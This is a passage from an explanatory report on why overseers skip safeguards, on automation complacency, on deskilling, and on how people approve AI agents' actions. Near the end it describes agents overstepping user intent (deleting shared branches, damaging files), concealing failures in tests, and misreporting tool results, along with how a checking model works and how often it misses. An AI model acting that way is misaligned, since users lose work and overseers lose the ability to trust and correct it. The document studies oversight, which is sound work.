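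The evidence for moral licensing has weakened. In 2015 Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg pooled 91 studies and found a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott reanalysed this literature in 2019 to account for unpublished studies that found no effect. One correction reduced the estimate to 0.18 and another to about zero. Licensing may still occur in some situations, but it is a weak basis for predicting what a particular overseer will do.

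The psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed a different account in 1958, based on how groups treat their leaders. Members who prove competent and follow the group's norms build up what he called idiosyncrasy credit, which they can later spend by departing from those norms. In experiments that Abrams, Randsley de Moura and Travaglino published in 2013, people judged a leader of their own group who broke the rules more leniently than an ordinary member who did the same.

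Most of the support for Hollander's account comes from laboratory groups and from people's reactions to short descriptions of leaders, so it is suggestive at best about real offices. Still, the account adds a point that theories about the leader's own mind leave out, which is that someone else usually has to grant or overlook an exception. If colleagues give a respected chief more latitude, the chief may receive an exemption without feeling entitled to one, or even without asking.

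### Power and exemptions from safeguards

Power can lead to exemptions by providing opportunities, without changing how anyone thinks. For example, the office that approves exceptions may report to the person asking for one. In one experiment with real payouts, leaders with more ways to divide money between themselves and their followers were better able to favour themselves, and a change in their moral reasoning did not account for this. Leaders with more followers, however, reasoned in a less principled way. Employers can reduce the opportunity by changing who approves requests, whether or not power also changes how people think.

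A psychological effect of power would help explain why overseers who exempt themselves from a rule keep it for everyone else. Someone who merely finds a safeguard slow has a reason to relax it for the whole organisation, whereas someone who feels entitled to judge others and to be excused themselves would keep it and ask for an exception. A head of security who did that might sincerely believe in the rule. But they could also be asking because they think their work is more urgent or their judgement is safer, and the request would look the same either way.

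Power explains much less about why safeguards fail in general, since ordinary employees break many of the same rules almost as often as their superiors. It also doesn't explain why one person follows some rules carefully and ignores others, since that person's rank doesn't change.

Power is also a poor explanation for the behavior of many people who now approve AI agents' actions. A programmer who answers an agent's permission prompts may have no subordinates and no authority over anyone else's safeguards. If that programmer approves commands too quickly, it is more likely because each check takes time and the programmer is confident that the command is safe.

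## The cost of safeguards and confidence in one's own judgement

A programmer who runs an AI agent all day might answer 200 permission prompts, while a colleague who uses it now and then answers five, so the same rule takes up forty times as much of the programmer's time. Overseers who use a system heavily may want to escape its safeguards simply because the safeguards burden them more than they burden other people. This explanation applies at any rank and doesn't depend on anyone feeling powerful or entitled.

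### A limited budget for compliance

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees' reasons were mainly the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves and, as they saw it, for the company. The researchers concluded that people will put only a limited amount of effort into their employer's security, and called this limit the compliance budget. They argue that compliance declines once people reach it.

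All of an employer's safeguards draw on the same budget of effort. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that summarises the research, the perceived load accumulates from task to task and matters more than the load someone could measure. A person may therefore skip a ten-second check if it comes at the end of a day full of logins and password changes. The two-hundredth prompt of the day also probably feels more tiring than the fifth, so the programmer's total burden may be more than forty times the colleague's.

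Seventeen interviews can show how employees describe their choices, but not how much compliance falls with each extra minute of effort. *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security*, a systematic review, lists the cost of a security measure among the factors reliably associated with secure behaviour. But the survey evidence on cost is mixed, and people's stated intentions are an imperfect guide to what they do under a deadline.

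### Shadow security

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) gives the fullest account of how employees respond to burdensome safeguards, based on an analysis of 118 interviews at one multinational company. All 118 interviewees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it.

Yet 47 described security procedures that slowed their work, and 53 had found a safeguard blocking a task altogether. Forty-three had responded to blocked tasks by using unapproved methods. One had learned to ask outside contacts to change a file's extension so it would get past the company's filter. Another copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, because this was quicker than following the policy. Thirteen mentioned employees using colleagues' accounts while they waited for their own access.

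Kirlappos and colleagues call these home-made arrangements "shadow security". Employees who think they can't comply with the official rule replace it with something they consider safe enough. The employee who deleted the files was trying to protect the information in them, but may not have known that deleted files can often be recovered.

Most of these people had little authority, but the study also describes some overseers in a dual role. Twenty-nine employees said their managers decided who could see which data. The three managers interviewed had no security training, and one made up the team's rules using personal judgement. Kirlappos and colleagues found that line managers went along with shadow security because, like their staff, they valued productivity over security.

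The interviewees were volunteers in lower and middle positions, and the interviewers did not press them to admit breaking rules. The counts therefore cover only people who raised a problem themselves, and workarounds may have been more common than the counts indicate. The study also does not compare the managers' compliance with their staff's.

### When ignoring advice makes sense

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that internet users who ignore security advice are often acting rationally. Everyone who follows the advice has to make an effort every day, but this helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

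Suppose an attack harms a fraction *p* of users each year, and each victim suffers a harm *H*. If a piece of advice lowers that fraction by Δ*p*, its average yearly benefit per user is Δ*p* × *H*. Following the advice makes sense only if the yearly burden is smaller than that. In Herley's example, an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours recovering. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so even advice that stopped the attack completely would waste time if following it took more than 0.98 seconds a day.

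The gap between effort and benefit is wider for phishing. Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim each year and again assumed that each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, so the average loss was about 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day to avoid that loss would take 365 minutes a year. Banks also refunded most stolen money, so customers who took precautions were largely using their own time to save the banks' money.

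Employees usually bear even less of the loss than bank customers do, because it falls on the employer, its clients or the public, and this makes them more likely to skip a check. But the employer pays for their time and has asked them to spend some of it protecting others. An employee who skips a check because it offers no personal benefit may be acting rationally and still be failing at the job. Herley also warned readers not to take the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies.

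Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested whether people weigh costs and risks in this way. They recruited 150 American online workers for a game with a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They told each player the chance that the account would be "hacked" (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much a second login step would reduce it. Players who chose the extra step had to enter a code from a text message at every login.

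More than half of the players made the choice that left them better off, after accounting for the value of their time. Players were more likely to choose protection, and to choose well, when the risk was higher. They also tended to stick with their first decision. Players' earlier choices explained about 35% of the variation in who used the extra step, and knowing how long the step took explained about 15%. People respond to how much time a safeguard takes, but habit seems to matter too, so an overseer who gets out of a check while the system is harmless may stay out after it becomes dangerous.

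### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company requires someone to read each request from an AI agent before approving it.

- Reading a request costs *c* = $1, about a minute of a well-paid person's time.
- The chance that a request is dangerous is *p* = 1 in 10,000.
- Reading catches a dangerous request with probability *q* = 0.5.
- A dangerous request that gets through causes a loss of *L* = $50,000.

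Reading a request costs $1 and is worth *p* × *q* × *L* = $2.50 to the organisation as a whole, so the rule is a good one.

Now suppose that the reviewer bears the whole cost of reading, because their manager judges them on finished work, but only a fifth of any loss. Reading is then worth $0.50 to the reviewer. Skipping it leaves them $0.50 better off overall, while everyone else loses $2.00. With these numbers, reading pays for the reviewer only if they bear more than 40% of the loss.

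Suppose also that the software won't let the reviewer click through without reading, so they need an exemption. If getting one takes $50 worth of forms and meetings, the exemption pays for itself after 100 requests.

| Requests a day | Reviewer saves per day | Others lose per day | Working days until the exemption pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $100 | $400 | half a day |
| 5 | $2.50 | $10 | 20 |

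Both reviewers have the same character, rank and incentive on each request, but the heavy user has much more reason to ask for an exemption. Exempting that person is also worse for everyone else, because it leaves 200 requests a day unread.

If dangerous requests were somewhat rarer, at fewer than 1 in 25,000, reading a request would be worth less than the $1 it costs, even to the organisation, and the reviewer who wanted to stop would be right. A reviewer can't easily tell from experience whether dangerous requests are that rare. At the original rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 200 requests a day would have an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous ones in ten days. The reviewer might then feel sure that the check was pointless when it was still worth two and a half times its cost.

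### Confidence and training

Overseers often know more than other people about the systems they oversee, which may make them readier to trust their own estimate of the danger. This seems to fit UpGuard's finding that the 40% of employees who said they had received AI safety training were also the most frequent users of unapproved tools. Greg Pollock, UpGuard's head of research, said that training does not curb such use and that "in fact, it increases it". According to CIO Dive, UpGuard's explanation was that people who know more about AI risks become more confident in judging those risks for themselves, even against company policy.

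That may be true, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish it. Companies may give training first to the people who already use AI most. Trained employees may also be better at recognising which tools their employer has not approved, and so report more unapproved use than untrained colleagues who behave the same way. UpGuard found the correlation among people who said they understood the security requirements, and that self-report measures confidence at least as much as knowledge.

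How much people use AI could explain the whole pattern. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found that AI literacy, which combines training, knowledge and self-rated skill, was the strongest predictor of how often employees used AI at work. People who use AI more will probably use more unapproved tools as well as more approved ones, even if they respect the rules as much as anyone else. AI literacy was also the strongest predictor of critical engagement, which includes checking AI output before using it, so the same people may use riskier tools and use them more carefully.

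To test whether training increases unapproved use, a company could train randomly chosen teams a few months before the rest and compare the two groups' network logs in the meantime.

*Beliefs about Cybersecurity Rules and Passwords* (Koppel, Blythe and colleagues, 2016), a small survey of 15 cybersecurity professionals and 13 general users, suggests that experts can respect rules in general and still see reasons to break them. The professionals had a better opinion of most rules, and 87% of them called login rules generally sensible, compared with 46% of the users. But 57% of the professionals thought most staff would feel justified in getting round a rule "so foolish that nothing else makes sense", compared with 42% of the users. With so few people, either gap could easily be chance. The question about foolish rules was also about other people's attitudes, so the professionals may have been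 describing what they had seen at work.

### Access to exemptions

Some overseers can grant their own exceptions or have the technical means to switch a safeguard off. In the worked example, a head of security who could sign their own exemption with $1 of effort would recover that cost after two requests, so even someone who rarely used the agent would have a reason to sign one. A general user in the survey by Koppel and colleagues complained that system administrators routinely managed systems from their ordinary accounts, despite a rule requiring separate ones.

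Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators. Interviewees at 26 of them reported unapproved use of AI, and some said the users included administrators with elevated permissions. This is weak evidence that the administrators' access led them to do this, because the same interviewees described the practice as common throughout their organisations, and anyone with a phone can open a public chatbot.

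Access should matter more where a safeguard is hard to get round. The one operator that reported no unapproved use attributed this to blocking AI tools early and comprehensively. At a company like that, only the few people who can lift the block could use unapproved tools. However, UpGuard reports that 41% of employees find a way round such blocks.

An administrator who finds a check quick and useful has no reason to switch it off, so access probably leads to exemptions by making it easier for administrators to switch off a check when it slows them down or when they are overconfident in their own judgement.

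### How to tell the explanations apart

Power, friction, confidence and access lead to different predictions about who will escape a safeguard.

| Explanation | Exemptions should rise with | A further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Rank, even among people who meet the safeguard equally often | Harsher judgement of others who break the same rule |
| Friction | The number of times a person meets the safeguard | Fewer exemptions at every rank once the check becomes quicker |
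| Confidence | Knowledge, or belief in one's own knowledge | Exemptions mainly from rules the person considers pointless |
| Access | Authority to grant the exception | Fewer exemptions once somebody else decides on them |

Existing data can't separate the four explanations because the same people tend to score highly on the traits behind all of them. A chief information security officer is senior, knows a great deal about security, may use AI every day and often helps decide who gets an exception. The high rate of unapproved AI use among security leaders would fit any of the four.

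An experiment could test whether power or friction better explains why overseers exempt themselves, by adapting the method of Redmiles and colleagues. Participants would review requests for real money, with a known chance that a bad one would wipe out part of a shared fund. The researchers would randomly vary whether a participant led a team, how many requests they received, whether they got a briefing on the risks, and whether they could switch off their own check or had to ask a stranger. If leaders sought exemptions more often than others with the same workload, that would give the power explanation some support. If workload mattered and leadership didn't, friction would be the better explanation. To check for a double standard, the researchers should also ask participants whether everyone with the same workload ought to get the exemption.

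A title that lasts an hour may not affect people as a real promotion does, so the experiment would need a companion study in a workplace. A large company could combine prompts into batches for randomly chosen teams, reducing friction only for those teams. It could also move decisions about exceptions from department heads to a central office at different times in different departments. It can't promote people at random, but it could follow the same employees before and after a promotion that left their workload unchanged. The study would have to count workarounds as well as formal exceptions, because a department head who could no longer approve an exception might simply ignore the rule.

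If participants who knew more about the risks were also right to skip some checks, their judgements about their own cases would complicate the results. The researchers would therefore need to include some worthless checks and see whether knowledgeable participants skipped only those.

### Experts who are right about a bad rule

Experts sometimes exempt themselves from a rule because it is useless. Herley gives several examples from the 2000s, including advice never to write passwords down, which many security experts questioned. A remote attacker can't read a password on paper in someone's wallet. Herley also pointed out that the people who gave such advice had little data to show that following it helped users. Some of the Swedish doctors who departed from prescribing guidelines may likewise have known that the evidence for those guidelines was thin. If an expert can tell that a check catches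 nothing, making them perform it wastes their expensive time.

Experts who exempt themselves are judging their own case. They bear all of the inconvenience but only part of the loss, so an honest mistake is more likely to favour the exemption. Their expertise may also not cover the risk in question. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that home-made security gives people a false sense of safety, because they protect against the dangers they understand. And an expert who is right that a rule is useless has a reason to get rid of it for everyone in the same position. An exemption for the expert alone is hard to justify on those grounds, unless their skill makes the check unnecessary only for them.

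Security departments aren't neutral either. They are held responsible for breaches but not for the time other people spend preventing them, so they have a reason to keep rules even when the time lost outweighs the harm prevented. Herley accused them of treating users' time as free. Only 20% of the professionals Koppel and colleagues surveyed said that anyone used employees' input when setting policy. An employer that wants a fair decision should therefore give it to someone who has figures for both the time a check takes and the harm it prevents, and who doesn't benefit from either outcome.

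That person also has to answer quickly. One employee told Kirlappos and colleagues that a new team member waited about four months for access to the systems the job required and used other people's logins in the meantime. The access came through when the team member was about to leave.

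## Why people watching reliable automation miss its failures

The third step in the argument is that overseers in a dual role become less attentive even when they keep a safeguard in place. Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and industrial control rooms decades before AI agents existed, and medical researchers have recently tested for it in doctors who use AI.

### Four ways to miss an error

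Four different problems can lead an overseer to approve a bad action:

- **Automation complacency** is checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, usually because it has been reliable. A programmer might read every file an agent changes in the first week, and by the third week read only the agent's summary.
- **Automation bias** is following an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for or weighing of evidence. A radiologist shows it by rating a suspicious mammogram as normal because the software did.
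- **Vigilance decline** is the loss of attention over time during a task in which little happens. It doesn't depend on trusting a machine. A guard who watches an empty car park on a screen will start to miss things even without any software to help.
- **Skill loss** is the decline of an ability that a person no longer practises. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and may lose the feel for what a draft has left out.

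The remedies differ too. A night's sleep will restore the guard's attention, but the lawyer needs to draft some contracts. The programmer needs a reason to think the agent might be wrong.

### A flight simulation from 1993

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic test of complacency. In its two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They manually kept a marker on target and managed the aircraft's fuel, while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice when the routine missed one.

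The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed constant, either high or low. For others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people monitoring automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring automation with variable reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable.

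Participants with three tasks seem to have moved their attention to the two that needed their hands, which would explain this pattern better than vigilance decline does. Vigilance decline should have affected participants who only monitored at least as much. An overseer in a dual role is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks. A programmer waiting for an agent's next request is usually also writing something else, whereas a dedicated reviewer is closer to the participants who only monitored.

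The experiment mainly compared constant with variable reliability, and some people in the constant groups had a routine that was consistently poor. It is therefore better evidence that people stop checking a system whose behaviour doesn't change than that they check less as a system improves. The experiment was also short and artificial. The routine had to fail often enough within half an hour for the researchers to measure anything, and no real aircraft was at risk.

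Seventeen years later, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Automation bias causes omission errors, when people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, when they act on a wrong recommendation. They thought the two problems overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

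According to the World Economic Forum article, professional pilots in flight simulators failed to act or followed faulty prompts about 55% of the time in scenarios where they could have checked information that would have revealed the problem.

"Simple practice" means repetition, which is different from experience of failure. In the 1993 study, participants whose automation varied in reliability kept catching its failures, perhaps because they kept having reasons to check it. An overseer whose agent has worked without trouble for months gets plenty of practice but has little reason to check.

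### When it makes sense to check rarely

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers' use of the word "complacent" served "to blame the operator" for what may be "the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance). Accident investigators also use the label often. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005 and listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them, a share so large that the label may not explain much about any one case.

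Moray and Inagaki also pointed out that attention is limited, so a sensible person will look at reliable equipment less often and will sometimes miss its failures. Suppose someone has to watch two gauges while doing other work, and can manage 70 glances an hour. A fault on either gauge shows for one minute and does the same harm if missed, but the first gauge develops faults far more often. To catch the most faults overall, the person should look at the first gauge once a minute, which uses 60 glances and catches all its faults. That leaves ten glances for the reliable gauge, one every six minutes, so the person misses five out of six of its faults.

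If a fault on the reliable gauge does enough extra harm, that gauge should get the 60 glances instead, and someone who still gave it ten would be complacent. AI agents may resemble this case, because an agent that almost never does anything destructive can still delete a company's database.

A count of missed failures is therefore not a fair test of complacency on its own. Researchers also need to work out how often people should check the system, given how often it fails, how much harm a failure does and what else people have to do. They then need to record how often people do check, for example by tracking their eyes or logging which files they open. A comparison group should do the same work without automation, since people miss things unaided too. Failures should be about as rare as in real use, because people who meet one every few minutes will learn to expect them.

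The 1993 experiment does not meet this standard because it measured what participants detected without establishing how often they should have looked. The constant groups may have looked too little, or the variable groups may have looked more than necessary.

Moray and Inagaki's objection matters most for deciding who is at fault. If a reviewer with 200 requests divides their attention sensibly and misses a dangerous one, they may deserve no blame, but their approval still doesn't protect anyone.

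### Doctors who receive wrong advice

More recent studies have tested experts in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses and grades the strength of the evidence.

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

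These gaps partly reflect the help that correct suggestions gave, so they overstate the harm compared with having no advice. A 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues avoided this problem by having ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study is the closest medical parallel to the 1993 experiment, because the readers had to notice something that the automation had missed.

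Errors were far more common in both experiments than they would be in a clinic, so the results don't measure how often this happens to patients. Sánchez treats the results as signals of a possible problem. Rarer errors could make the problem better or worse, since readers would encounter fewer of them but would also have less reason to be wary.

A chatbot's advice about a diagnosis is closer to an agent's request for approval, because both are proposals in fluent language. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether wrong advice from a large language model misleads doctors who know about AI and can choose whether to consult the model. According to Sánchez, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers gave them six written cases and randomly assigned them to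 receive either the model's normal suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. The doctors who received the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately.

Training therefore didn't fully protect these doctors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Both groups also received AI advice, so the trial does not show whether the doctors with faulty suggestions did worse than they would have without any.

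People defer to advice from other people as well as from machines. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. But doctors do not always defer. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though the trial did not test this.

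AI can also improve overall results even when people miss some of its errors. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.0. That comparison matters most to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software. But it doesn't measure whether the human readers work as a safeguard, which depends on how many of the software's mistakes they caught.

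### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

An overseer who pays full attention must still be able to recognise an error. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, is the best-known account of how automation undermines that ability. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what one might expect.

Designers who see operators as unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. Operators usually still have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

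Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring automation. Citing vigilance research from 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a written log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People can also press a compulsory approval button without noticing what they are approving.

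Operators may also be unable to judge what they see. A company often installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors. The operator then can't check each decision as it happens, only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task" when the company chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

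Taking over from automation is also difficult because physical skills decline without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting in a few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for years may perform like a novice. Knowledge of the plant fades too when operators rarely need it, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for using it. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

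Bainbridge worried that automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Careful checking can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

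*Ironies of Automation* draws on earlier research but is mainly an argument, and it did not test its prediction about later generations. Some of the difficulties it describes also depend on how little time the operator has. A programmer can often pause an agent for an hour to study what it has done, which nobody can do with an aircraft in flight. The programmer still needs skill, because a pause is of little use to someone who can't tell a safe database command from a dangerous one.

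### Endoscopists working without AI

Colonoscopy gives researchers an unusual chance to measure skill loss. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they look. Because doctors don't use the software for every patient, researchers can compare how well the same doctors work without it before and after they get used to having it.

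Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI software. Sánchez summarises the results, which cover 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced endoscopists. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

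That is a large decline for three months, but the study had no comparison group that never used AI. Changes in the mix of patients, or seasonal differences, could account for some of it.

A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

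| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range includes a modest loss but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate of 31% lower odds. However, the Polish estimate is also uncertain, and the two studies counted different things.

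The Norwegian results for inexperienced doctors are less informative. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. They were also still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have become used to waiting for a prompt without losing the ability to spot an adenoma. This fits an earlier finding by Troya and colleagues that endoscopists' eyes travel a shorter distance when the software is on.

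Other research gives some reason for optimism. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced the software, though ordinary learning could have offset a loss over the study's three years. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally, but the study looked back at the records of only six endoscopists.

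Routine use of AI may therefore sometimes weaken unaided performance, but the evidence doesn't show that it generally destroys skill. All of these doctors also kept examining patients themselves. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets much less practice.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who delegate work get less practice in looking for evidence, doubting claims and building knowledge. Newcomers may never develop the expertise that checking requires. People whose judgement has weakened approve more carelessly, and if developers train agents on these approvals, the agents may become harder to oversee.

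Finally, careless approval can feed back into how agents behave. Developers commonly train language models on people's reactions to their output, and often evaluate deployed agents by measures such as how often users disapprove. A tired overseer might approve a plan because it reads smoothly, when an alert one might reject it for not explaining why the agent needs to delete a folder. If training treats every approval as a sign of good work, however alert the overseer was, it will reward smooth plans whether or not they are sound. Even if no developer intends it, agents could then come to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careless approval easier still.

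The steps have very different levels of support.

| Step | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers pay less attention to routine checks | Experiments with older automation; accounts from users of agents | Measured for older automation, reported for agents |
| Overseers lose the skills that checking needs | Studies of other uses of AI, including the mixed results from colonoscopy | Conjectured for people who oversee agents |
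| Reviewers rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes automated tests | Research on experienced developers who use coding agents | Observed, but lost skill may not be the cause |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents' output easier to approve and harder to check | Analogy with models that flatter their users | Conjectured |
| Agents learn which failures their overseers tend to miss | Tests in which agents concealed failures | Concealment observed, learning from overseers' lapses conjectured |

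Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty and call the feedback loop "potential". They also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding concerns brain activity during a writing task and doesn't establish that the writers became worse at spotting errors.

They note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they see as a reason to doubt that human feedback will correct bad behaviour. But this also weakens the loop, because if human approvals count for less in training, careless ones will do less damage there. The loop's strength depends on how much developers rely on users' approvals and whether they filter out the hasty ones.

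The main objection is that these effects are modest and that people will adapt. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents differ from search engines, that users already report trouble staying attentive, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. They also cite research in which better reasoning made models more prone to "tool hallucination", which means inventing tools or misreporting what a tool had done.

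The point about speed seems the most persuasive, because a user who has learned over six months where an agent tends to fail may find that the next version fails somewhere else. However, we would expect people new to a tool to report difficulty even if they later adapted. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that simple practice doesn't cure complacency counts against the objection, but the 1993 results for participants using automation of variable reliability support it, since people can stay alert when they keep seeing a system fail.

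The three-phase design of the Norwegian trial could help settle the question for programmers. Researchers would plant known errors in code and measure how many each programmer caught before using an agent, at intervals during a year of using one, and after a month without it. If the catch rate fell and stayed low after that month, that would suggest lost skill. If it recovered only once they stopped using the agent, the problem would be a habit of attention. If it recovered while they were still using the agent, they would have adapted.

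## How people review AI agents' requests for permission

Most measurements of how people oversee AI agents come from programming, where agents are used most. Anthropic says that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The people who answer its permission prompts therefore rely on it for much of their work.

### From single approvals to standing permissions

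Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a bug. The agent's language model picks a tool and writes an action, often a command for the computer's command line, or "shell". Before the action runs, Claude Code checks it against a list of rules. A built-in rule allows the agent to read files, because reading a file changes nothing. If no rule covers the action, Claude Code shows a permission prompt, and the programmer can allow the action once, allow it and choose "don't ask again", or refuse.

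Choosing "don't ask again" creates a standing permission, and users can also write these permissions themselves. A narrow one might let the agent run a tool that formats code. A broad one might let it run any Python program, which comes close to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet. Users who want no prompts can start a session in bypass mode.

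Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of the rules were broad. Anthropic counts 5% that allowed any shell command and another 43% that were nearly equivalent in practice.

62% of users had either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. That figure includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" once and people who never see a prompt. Clearer evidence comes from the 25% of interactive sessions that began with permissions bypassed, so that nobody was approving individual actions at the start.

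*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, automatic approval of the agent's requests contributed to the damage. Some of the users in those 80 cases had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because people don't report sessions that go well.

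### An automated check in place of the prompt

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a check by an AI model. Since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, explains the steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match the user's narrow standing permissions. Auto mode suspends the broad ones, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
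2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, since the programmer can review them afterwards.
3. Everything else goes to the checking model. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons at more length and may let the action through.
4. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

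The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive one couldn't sway the decision.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a code project), and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server. The check should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

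In March, Anthropic reported that the check blocked 0.4% of safe actions in a test on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

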